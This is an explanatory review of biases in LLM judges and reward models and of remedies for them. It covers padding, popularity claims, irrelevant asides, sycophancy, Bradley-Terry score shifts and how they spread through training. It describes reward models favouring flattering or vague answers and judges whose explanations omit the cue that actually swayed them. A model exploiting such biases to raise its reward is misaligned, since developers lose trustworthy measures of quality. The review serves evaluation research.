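The five LLM judges are biased against padding, as Lukassen and colleagues define bias. A reader who has to get through a long answer might call this good judgment, and the way CALM built its pairs strongly supports that view.

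The better answer is better mainly because it is clearer, and CALM's description of clarity includes "concise language and structure". Padding can therefore remove what made the answer better, as an emotional rewrite can. The labels would be more reliable if the better answer were correct and the worse one false, because padding does not make a correct answer false.

However, every judge in the study received an explicit instruction to ignore answer length, so a judge that marks an answer down merely for being long is disobeying it. But a judge can ignore length and still object to repetition or to an explanation that is hard to follow, and the verdicts alone don't show which happened. Many of the rival answers were also quite bad, and some readers would surely prefer a long-winded solution to one that uses words like "boom" and "dude".

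At least part of the penalty is probably justified, and it is less worrying than the old preference for long answers. Both answers in these pairs are correct, so the penalty never led a judge to choose a false one. Rewarding padding during training teaches a model to write more and more of it, while a mild penalty teaches it to be brief. The penalty becomes harmful if it extends to useful material, such as a warning or a second reason. Tests with relevant additions as long as the padding would show whether current judges can distinguish the two.

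The stated criterion gives clearer guidance on off-topic text. A judge deciding only whether an explanation is correct should ignore an off-topic sentence about Saturn, just as a judge of code should ignore an unused function.

### What irrelevant detail does to people

Education researchers call interesting but irrelevant material "seductive details". In the experiments reported in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (Harp and Mayer, 1998), students read an explanation of how lightning forms. Some versions added entertaining facts about lightning that did not help explain it. Students who read those versions remembered fewer of the main points and did worse at applying the explanation to new problems. This gives judges a good reason to penalize such details in answers meant to teach.

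Irrelevant material can, however, raise people's ratings of explanations. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with a good or a bad explanation. Half of the explanations also mentioned irrelevant brain research. They asked 81 adults without special knowledge, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts to rate how satisfying each explanation was.

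All three groups preferred the good explanations. The novices and the students, but not the experts, also found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, and the effect was especially strong for bad explanations. Mentioning the brain also made the explanations longer, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of content from that of length either.

Together, the two lines of research suggest that AI judges could learn to reward impressive digressions. Developers train many judges on human ratings, and people may give high ratings to material that makes an answer less useful to them. The contrast between novices and experts also suggests testing judges on questions that are hard for them, where they can't easily detect that a detail is irrelevant.

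None of the experiments on AI judges described here varied how interesting the irrelevant material was. Wang and colleagues wrote a fairly interesting digression about the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who never won a Nobel Prize despite many nominations, but they used it only in the examples meant to teach judges to ignore distractions. The test itself used the remark about hiking.

A direct test would compare two off-topic sentences of equal length, one interesting and one dull. For the answer about winter, these could be "The rings of Saturn consist mostly of water ice" and "The office stores its spare paper in a cupboard", which both have nine words and don't help to explain the seasons. People would first rate many such sentences for interest, so that the result didn't depend on one example. The researchers would then add each sentence to the better and the worse answer in turn. If judges treated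 interesting and dull sentences alike, they would be reacting to length or irrelevance. If they favored answers with the interesting ones, even when asked only about accuracy, they would be rewarding entertainment.

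## Close calls, hidden shifts in scores, and reward models

The same sentence can influence a judge equally in two comparisons but change only one of the verdicts. A verdict shows which answer won, but not by how much. A reward model's scores also show the margin, and training uses those scores.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Developers usually train reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B:

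- P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people preferred get high probabilities.

Suppose that "Most people agree that this is the reason" always adds 0.8 points to the score of the worse answer:

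| Lead of the better answer | Its probability without the cue | Its probability with the cue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | Changes |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | Stays |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Stays |

The cue is equally strong in all three rows, but only the first verdict changes. In the last row, even the probability hardly changes, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. The constant effect is easier to see in the odds, because adding 0.8 points always multiplies the worse answer's odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, just as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 would.

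If this is right, the number of changed verdicts depends on the answer pairs as much as on the judge. A cue that shifts a score by 0.8 points can change many verdicts in a collection of close pairs, but none in a collection where the better answer always leads by a full point.

### Which verdicts change

Typed decision models return a probability with every verdict, so they can be used to test this. Lukassen and colleagues found that when a cue was added, 30% of verdicts with an initial probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of initial probability roughly halved the odds of a change, after allowing for differences between models, tests, data sources and answer lengths.

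The pattern is less sharp than the formula suggests. A cue worth exactly 0.8 points that pulled against the model's verdict would change it whenever the model had given that verdict a probability below 0.69, and never above that. But the 30% and 3% figures combine weak cues, such as the remark about pasta, with strong ones, such as a claimed majority of 90%. Many cues also pulled toward the answer the model had already chosen, so they couldn't change the verdict.

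These figures leave out two kinds of cue, an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer, because they changed even confident verdicts. A cue has to be worth at least 4.6 points to overturn a verdict given with a probability of 0.99. An emotional rewrite could have that large an effect by making the answer less clear. But the invented citations left the rest of the answer unchanged, so the models must penalize the citations themselves heavily.

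A probability near 0.5 is therefore a useful warning, but a high probability is no guarantee. Solar Decide was overconfident on the preference data, where it was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right in only 67% of cases. Realistic confidence doesn't protect against bias. D1 and Perplexity Decider had the most realistic probabilities on this data, yet popularity notes swayed Perplexity Decider far more than D1.

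Counting changed verdicts misses many effects. With popularity notes, citations, emotional rewrites or swapped answers, the median typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts although its probability moved by more than 0.10. Verdicts changed about as often. Chance can't explain these shifts, because the median model's probability moved by only 0.003 on average when it got the same prompt again. Even this count probably misses some strong effects on confident verdicts, as in the last row of the table, where a 0.8-point cue moves the probability by only 0.05.

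### Whether different judges change on the same prompts

If verdicts change on close calls, and a pair that is close for one judge is usually close for another, different judges should change their verdicts on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how prone verdicts were to change on each prompt, separately for typed decision models and for the LLM judges of 2026. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95.

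This correlation is between the judges' underlying tendencies, with chance and differences between judges removed, so it doesn't mean that two judges agree on 95% of prompts. Actual verdicts overlap much less, especially with popularity notes, where a change in one typed decision model's verdict did little to predict a change in another's. Some of the correlation probably comes from the design of the tests. Nearly all judges rejected emotional answers, so an emotional rewrite of the better answer tended to change every judge's verdict, whether or not the pair was close.

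Still, a second judge is a weaker check than it seems if both judges fail on the same material. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar result from rubric grading. In the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, about 96% of LLM verdicts repeated Jev's mistake.

### Why hidden shifts matter in training

If a cue reduces the better answer's lead from 3 points to 2.2, the result of a benchmark that counts wins doesn't change, but the smaller lead can still affect training because many methods use the score itself as the reward.

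Suppose a model in training writes four answers to the question about winter, which a reward model would score at 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 points without any popularity claims. The last answer contains such a claim, which adds 0.8 points, raising its score to 2.6 and the group's average to 2.15. Some common training methods make answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. These methods would reinforce the worst of the four answers and discourage the other three.

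Close calls are probably common in training, since the answers in each group come from the same model and are often similar in quality. The pressure disappears only when all answers contain the claim, because the bonus then raises every score equally.

A very small bias in scoring can change which answer a reward model prefers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) prints two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.0468 points to a short, correct answer and −3.0312 to a longer one with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone". By the Bradley-Terry formula, the false answer had a 50.4% chance of being preferred, so a bonus of 0.02 points for its length or formatting would explain its higher score.

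### Why the usual tests don't fit reward models

Reward models are important in training, but most of the experiments on popularity claims and irrelevant content don't include them. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine CALM tests. Five of these, including the tests for bandwagon and distraction bias, depend on the order or labels of the answers, so they don't work on a model that scores one answer at a time.

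The obstacle is only where the cue appears, though. A researcher could add "Most people agree that this is the reason" or the sentence about Saturn to an answer and compare the scores before and after.

### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for five other properties in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*:

- length
- structure, meaning the use of lists
- jargon
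- sycophancy, or agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad statements instead of a few specific ones

For each of 100 questions per property, GPT-4o used RATE's double rewrite to produce two versions of an answer, one with more of the property and one with less. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both versions, and three LLM judges chose between them. People also compared the versions, with three judging each pair and the majority deciding.

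The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 34%. They chose the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. They also chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs and the more structured version in about 90%, but people chose the more structured version just as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs.

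Averaged over the five properties, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration. The rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. But if reward models choose the version with jargon 48% of the time and people choose it 21% of the time, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. So the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which answers with jargon people would like, but they didn't favor jargon overall.

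The human verdicts were also uncertain. The paper's agreement rate for length implies that all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the pairs with a clear majority. Agreement was far higher for vagueness, but those raters were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise in language technology. They knew what the study was about, so the vagueness result, one of the study's strongest, is less independent than the others.

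The paper's instructions for removing structure are identical to those for removing sycophancy and don't mention lists. This is probably a copying error, since the reward models could hardly have preferred the structured version so clearly if both versions had contained lists.

### How close these properties come to irrelevant padding

Vagueness comes closest. GPT-4o was instructed to cover a wider range of related aspects briefly, without much detail. In one example, it added vague remarks on applications, challenges and future directions to an answer about research on clarifying questions. A reward model that prefers this version rewards breadth that gives the reader very little information.

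Length comes second. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise also gains new information, including examples such as jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. A preference for the longer version may be partly due to these details.

All five properties leave the answer on topic, so none is like adding a sentence about Saturn. None is a popularity claim either. Sycophancy is the closest, but agreeing with the person who asked is different from claiming that most people agree with the answer.

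### Tracing the preferences to training data

All four reward models were trained on the same human preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs to see whether the models' preferences came from that data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon.

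The researchers then measured how strongly each property predicted preferences on their own test pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favor the properties, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavored them. The researchers describe the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the difference in direction matters more.

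Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. This explanation fits the models' preference for jargon, which people favored slightly in the training data but not in the test. It fits length less well, because the link between length and human preference was about the same in the training data as in the test, where people usually chose the shorter version. Some of the models' preference for length may therefore come from elsewhere, such as the language models they were built from.

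### Training on counterfactual pairs

A stronger test of the role of data is to change the data and see whether the preference changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given property, and had GPT-4o add the property to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per property, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

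| Property | How often the reward models chose the altered version | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

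A few hundred examples were enough to change what the models rewarded, and their scores on a general benchmark stayed almost the same. But the models clearly moved closer to people's preferences only on vagueness and jargon. On structure and sycophancy, their disagreement with people may have increased. The new pairs always put the property on the rejected answer, which teaches a model to penalize it rather than ignore it. This is unhelpful for structure, which people liked as much as the models did.

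GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs, with much the same instructions. Both versions in each pair were rewrites, so a general penalty on GPT-4o's style can't explain the improvement. But the reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's particular way of being vague, in which case the improvement would be smaller on vague answers from other writers.

### Direct tests of popularity claims and irrelevant content

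No published experiment seems to have measured how a popularity claim changes a reward model's score. Zhou and colleagues come close with JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases and includes seven reward models. But their popularity claim is a note that refers to an answer by its label, so they list bandwagon bias as not applicable to any of the seven. They also don't test off-topic text.

They do provide the best evidence of hidden shifts in reward models. For most of the biases they tested on these models, they weakened a property in the better answer and strengthened it in the worse one. The better answer's average lead then shrank in all seven models, by 7 to 8% in two recent Skywork models and by 30 to 45% in the other five.

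In one older Skywork model, the average lead fell by almost a third, from 8.23 to 5.76 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair with the average lead would keep the same verdict, and its probability would fall only from 0.9997 to 0.997. But many pairs had a much smaller lead, and the model reversed about 21% of its correct verdicts.

The rewriting may have made the worse answer slightly more useful, which would justify some of the rise in its score and some of the better answer's lost lead. An AI judge checked that the better answer was still better after the rewriting, but not whether it was better by as much as before.

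The length test, which is the closest to padding, reversed between 12.5% and 38.2% of the reward models' correct verdicts. Results on an older benchmark from *OffsetBias* (2024) seem similar. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B chose the right answer in only 41% of that benchmark's length tests, and RM-Mistral-7B in only 47%, though these tests appear to contain just 17 different pairs. None of the benchmark's six categories concerns popularity.

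### Meaningless text and answers to the wrong question

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models and three LLM judges trained for similar comparisons. Their 28 alterations included adding irrelevant text, such as a random web address, a made-up Twitter handle or repeated phrases like "and true is true". All ten models became less accurate under the alterations as a whole, and in some cases they did worse than chance. The reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

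Most of these tests altered both answers in the same way, so the results show whether irrelevant text disrupts a comparison, but not whether an answer gains by including it. They also show a limit of the Bradley-Terry example. If an alteration always added the same number of points, the additions would cancel out and the ranking would never change, so the size of the effect must depend on the answer.

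In one alteration, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. These comments don't affect what a program does. Like an answer that praises itself, they are unsupported judgments, though they include no claim about what most people think.

A different test replaces the whole answer with an off-topic one. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, gave eight reward models 226 pairs in which the worse answer responds to a related but different request. The pairs come from LLMBar, the collection designed to mislead judges:

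| Reward model | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 92% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 81% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 67% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 52% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 52% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 47% |

Half of the models did about as well as chance. A model that ignored the question would do the same, so this doesn't mean that they reward off-topic answers. The misleading answers may also be better written. Still, a reward model that often accepts an answer to the wrong question is unlikely to detect a single irrelevant sentence. The models that did well could also miss one, because the rest of such an answer is on topic.

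The closest thing to an interesting aside is what *RewardExplainer* calls "scope broadening", which means adding related material that nobody asked for. In its example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the answer also mentions precision and recall, two other measures of performance. Scope broadening was one of six habits, including needless length, that the researchers derived from 50 answer pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. These habits seemed to raise scores without making answers better.

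The same study found that RM-Mistral-7B tends to favor direct answers without digressions. Both findings could be true if the model gives higher scores to related extras and lower scores to rambling. But the paper doesn't report how many points scope broadening adds, and precision and recall are much more closely related to the question than Saturn's rings are to winter.

There is therefore no direct evidence on how popularity claims affect reward models, and for irrelevant content there are only related tests, on openly available and mostly small models. The results for LLM judges don't show whether a reward model would raise or lower its scores in response to popularity claims, because GPT-4o lowered its scores when answers contained such claims and Qwen 2 7B raised them.

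### What training makes of a preference

In theory, even a small bonus can have a large effect. Many training methods maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of every answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A popularity claim worth 0.8 points then multiplies the odds that an answer contains one by e^(0.8/β), as long as answers with and without a claim score equally well otherwise. If 1% of answers contained a claim before training, the ideal solution would contain this many:

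| Weight of the penalty (β) | Answers with a popularity claim after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

Real training usually stops well before this point, and developers may notice and correct the habit. But the calculation shows why a cue that changes few verdicts can still matter.

Length provides real evidence that a reward model's preferences reach the models it trains. Shinoda and colleagues took 60,000 prompts with five answers each and had a reward model pick the best and the worst answer to every prompt. They then trained two language models to prefer the chosen answers. In some runs, they first subtracted one point from an answer's score for every 1,000 characters. These are the average lengths of the answers that the models wrote afterwards:

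| Reward model used | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| GRM | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| FsfairX | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,571 | 1,400 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,881 | 1,611 |

Without the penalty, answers became 11 to 28% longer. Changing only the scores made them much shorter, so the reward model's preferences must have caused much of the difference. The longer answers had more than extra padding. After training with GRM, Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 32% to 47%, and it also rose in a version of the benchmark that corrects for length.

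Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the usual way and another to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. They then used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or as training data. An LLM judge preferred the results from the more stable model in up to 59% of comparisons, and the advantage remained when the researchers controlled for length. An unstable reward model therefore seems to lower quality somewhat, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

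It is unknown whether popularity claims or irrelevant facts would spread in the same way. Training can only reinforce what a model already writes sometimes. A chatbot will rarely claim that 93% of people agree with its solution, but it may well write that something is "widely accepted" or add a related but unnecessary fact. Training has more chances to reinforce these milder habits, but nobody seems to have counted how often they appear before and after training.

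## What reduces these effects

The surest way to keep a note from swaying a judge is to leave it out of the prompt. Developers can omit vote counts, popularity labels and remarks about an answer's writer, and call the answers A and B. This adds no expense and completely removes the effect of these notes. It isn't always an option, because sales figures, for example, may be relevant to a shopping assistant's recommendations.

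This remedy doesn't work for claims inside an answer, because the judge has to read the answer. A filter could delete "93% of people agree with this solution" without losing anything, but a good answer may need to state what people believe. A filter also wouldn't stop a model in training from writing popularity claims, because they would neither raise nor lower its reward.

A more cautious approach is to judge the answer with and without the suspicious sentence and have a person review the cases where the verdict changes. This takes roughly twice as much judging.

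### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

When the cue has to stay, the cheapest remedy is an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested three additions to the judge's instructions, using the same five judges as in their experiments with popularity notes:

- A targeted prompt warns against four biases. On popularity, it tells the judge to "Make up your own mind first before looking at what others think."
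- Worked examples show the judge how to resist a bias, with five examples per bias. In one of them, 90% of chemistry students supposedly chose the wrong formula for sulfuric acid, and the explanation calls this irrelevant.
- A self-reflection prompt asks the judge to check its reasoning for bias, without naming any particular bias.

The researchers tried these on preference pairs from Truthy-DPO and on chemistry questions with ten options. The table shows the judges' average accuracy in percent:

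| Condition | Preference pairs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| No popularity note | 64 | 50 |
| Note, no remedy | 47 | 50 |
| Note and targeted prompt | 66 | 48 |
| Note and self-reflection | 57 | 58 |
| Note and worked examples | 74 | 54 |

On the preference pairs, the targeted prompt raised accuracy by 19 points, slightly more than the note had lowered it. Self-reflection recovered a bit more than half of the loss. Worked examples added 27 points, leaving the judges 10 points more accurate than without any note.

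Removing a bias can't explain those extra 10 points. The examples may have made the judges more careful in general, or they may have taught them to reject whatever is popular. The note always named the wrong one of two answers, so a judge could always be right by picking the other one. Repeating the test with notes that name the better answer would settle this. If accuracy fell, the examples would have given the judges a bias against popular answers.

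The chemistry results are harder to interpret because the note hadn't lowered average accuracy there. The 4-point gain from worked examples comes entirely from Llama 3.3, which rose from 43% to 81%, although it had scored only 35% without a note. The other four judges lost 5 points on average. Self-reflection helped all five judges, by 3 to 13 points and 8 on average, but accuracy varied a lot between the study's experiments. GPT-4o got 53% of the unaltered chemistry questions right in the popularity experiment and only 30% in the one on off-topic remarks. The gain is therefore weak evidence that self-reflection reduces bandwagon bias.

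Llama 3.3 is the clearest test of remedies for off-topic remarks because it was strongly biased to begin with. On the preference pairs, it was right 45% of the time when the remark about hiking concerned the better answer and 73% when it concerned the worse one, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 30 points both with the targeted prompt, which tells the judge to filter out irrelevant details, and with self-reflection. Worked examples nearly closed it, with accuracy of 59% and 58%, and average accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b can't confirm this result because their gaps were only 6 and 4 points before any remedy. Worked examples also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in chemistry by 17 points when the remark was about a wrong option.

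### Warnings against claims inside the answer

Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B grade wrong solutions from one mathematics benchmark, with a warning to "Ignore any attempts to persuade you for a higher score". The warning partly reduced the effect of some persuasion techniques, such as appeals to pity and to the judge's past verdicts, but did little against others, such as mentioning the effort behind the solution.

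Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to raise the scores further. According to Hwang and colleagues, the judge often repeated the persuasive sentences in its justification. But reasoning doesn't always hurt, since DeepSeek-R1 resisted popularity notes better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

This experiment covers only one judge and one benchmark. It is better evidence about persuasion in general than about popularity, because the majority claim raised this judge's average score by only 1.8% without a warning, which left little for a warning to reduce.

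How much an instruction helps also depends on how much damage the cue did. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the targeted prompt raised Llama 3.3's accuracy on the preference pairs from 40% to 66%, which made up for almost all of the note's damage. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a similar instruction, and its accuracy with popularity notes rose only from 65.6% to 66.4%. But the notes seem to have lowered that judge's accuracy very little, since it was right 65% of the time on pairs from the same source with no note and the answers swapped.

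All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges often start with a smaller bias, so instructions may do less for them.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, the reasoning-based bias detector, to check a judge's verdicts. It works in a loop:

1. The judge compares two answers and gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict. It writes an analysis and concludes whether the verdict is biased.
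3. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The loop ends when the detector is satisfied or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers created training data by recording a judge's verdicts with and without a cue. They labeled a verdict biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model wrote an analysis of each case, and the researchers kept about 1,670 that reached the correct label. The training covered popularity notes, answer length, answer order and emotional tone, but not irrelevant content.

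The 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy when popularity notes were present from about 55% to 65%, averaged over eight judges from 2024. For GPT-4o, most of the gain came from reading the detector's analysis. Its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.6% when it was told only that its verdict was probably biased, and to 59.0% when it could read the whole analysis. Larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to keep a verdict that the detector had flagged as biased.

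Much of the improvement seems to have little to do with undoing the note's effect. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points, but the share of pairs that a judge got right both with and without the note rose by only 4.1. The remaining 5.8 points came from pairs that the judge had got wrong even without a note. The detector's analysis may serve as a second opinion on the answers, or it may push judges away from the popular answer, which was always the worse one in this test.

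The researchers partly ruled out the second explanation by running the detector on pairs in which the majority was right. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels misclassified most of these pairs, while the version trained on analyses remained reliable. This check covered the detector's conclusions but not the judges' final verdicts.

The detector also helped on two outside benchmarks with popularity notes added:

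| Benchmark | No detector | 8-billion-parameter detector | 14-billion-parameter detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 69.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| JudgeBench | 57.8% | 59.5% | 62.4% |

A check takes about 1.5 seconds and costs about $0.0024, or around $350 for 148,000 verdicts. For notes, deleting the note and asking the judge again is simpler. A detector would be more useful for claims inside answers, where deletion is harder, but Yang and colleagues tested theirs only on notes.

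### Debates and panels

Several judges might correct each other's mistakes. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 439 pairs from CALM and 480 from MT-bench. In each debate, a judge scored both answers, a critic responded, and the judge could then revise its scores, for three rounds in total. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree.

The first round of debate made verdicts less stable in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both datasets. With popularity notes, the average robustness rate fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on the CALM pairs and from 0.75 to 0.71 on MT-bench. It didn't recover in later rounds.

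Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but they did not measure how often a debate reaches a different verdict when the prompt stays the same. A critic that is supposed to disagree probably makes verdicts less repeatable with or without a popularity note. Another of their tests supports this. When they merely asked the judges to reason before judging, debate lowered the share of unchanged verdicts on the CALM pairs from 0.84 to 0.73, a bigger drop than with popularity notes. Extra randomness could therefore explain the whole drop with popularity notes, and debate may not have increased the effect of the notes at all.

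The researchers also had a meta-judge read several judges' verdicts and either pick one or write its own. With popularity notes and all four models on the panel, the average robustness rate on the CALM pairs was 0.70 when the meta-judge picked a verdict and 0.72 when it wrote one, compared with 0.73 for a single judge. The panel cost several times as much to run and did not reduce the effect.

Every judge on these panels saw the same note. Hiding the note from some judges might make a panel more useful, but it would be simpler to hide it from all of them. The study did not cover off-topic remarks.

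*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the small judge Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar after debating the much stronger GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so the debate was no more accurate than using GLM-5.1 alone. Some of Qwen3-4B's improvement may also not have come from the debate, because the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

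### Why extra votes add little

Majority voting works well when judges make independent mistakes, as in Condorcet's theorem. The same July 2026 audit measured how far AI judges are from this ideal. Let p be the accuracy of a single vote and ρ the correlation between the errors of different votes on the same question. If ρ is 0, the votes are independent, and if it is 1, they are all right or all wrong together. The audit assumes that the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question according to a beta distribution:

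- q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

A high ρ pushes q toward 0 or 1, so the judge almost always gets a given question wrong or almost always gets it right, and asking again rarely changes whether its answer is right.

On LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated votes by MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. If a judge is right 70% of the time, five independent votes would raise accuracy to 84%, but the formula predicts just under 71% when ρ is 0.7. The formula's predictions were within 2 points of the juries' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

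The audit's jury example is less informative because its judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is wrong more often than right. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Starting from 46.3%, even five independent votes would lower its accuracy to about 43%.

Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would. The audit tested answer order and padding but not popularity claims. A mixed jury may work better against popularity notes, because in the study by Lukassen and colleagues the notes mostly changed different judges' verdicts on different pairs. Judges unaffected by a note could sometimes outvote those it swayed.

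### Why the judge's explanation is a weak check

A person could read the judge's explanation and discard any verdict that relies on the cue, but this works only if the explanation mentions the cue. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether it does, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added notes about when a text was written or who wrote it, and asked the models for a verdict with a brief reason.

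The notes clearly affected the judges' choices. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the notes dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but in only 42% when the dates were swapped. None of the explanations, from either judge and with any of the notes, cited a date or a source as a reason. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

The prompt asked the judges to consider correctness and clarity, which may have steered their explanations toward those qualities. The study also didn't test popularity claims or off-topic remarks, which judges sometimes mention. But even when a judge explicitly rejects the note, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, the note may still have affected its verdict. Removing the cue and comparing the verdicts is a much better test than reading the explanation.

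### Editing a reward model's last step

A reward model gives no explanation and usually follows no instructions, so developers have to change the model itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by training on new answer pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining and edit only the last step of the calculation. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then combines them into a score:

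- r = w · h + b

The weights w determine how much each number counts, and b is a constant. BiasReducer looks for a direction C in the list along which the numbers change with a property such as length. It then reduces the weight on that direction:

- w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for accuracy and one that is 1 if the answer contains a popularity claim and 0 otherwise. If the weights are 2 and 0.8, a claim adds 0.8 points. If C points along the second number, λ = 0.5 cuts the bonus to 0.4 points and λ = 1 removes it. In a real model, the direction for length may overlap with the one for useful detail, so a strong edit can make the scores less accurate. The researchers therefore used separate preference data to choose the strength of each edit, and allowed only a limited loss of accuracy on that data.

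The method finds the directions using controlled rewrites that add or remove a property, as well as natural differences between answers. The seven properties covered are length, wordiness, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each new dataset, the method selects the edits that seem most relevant, and it doesn't need information about which answers are better.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose on all three benchmarks:

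| Benchmark | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

These tests measure bias rather than general accuracy. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, the worse answer always has the more attractive style, so a model that unfairly penalized style would also score better. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edited models were still right only about half the time.

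The results after training are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original, but only to 285 with the edited version. An AI judge rated the shorter answers slightly higher for quality on average, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29.

The seven properties don't include popularity claims or off-topic content, and JudgeBiasBench doesn't test reward models on either. In principle, researchers could add popularity claims as an eighth property, since they are easy to insert and remove.

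### Holding some of the model's signals constant

Shinoda and colleagues adjust the reward model while it scores an answer, which requires no retraining. They look for neurons, the model's small computing units, whose activity rises or falls with one of five properties: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values so that the neurons no longer respond to the answer.

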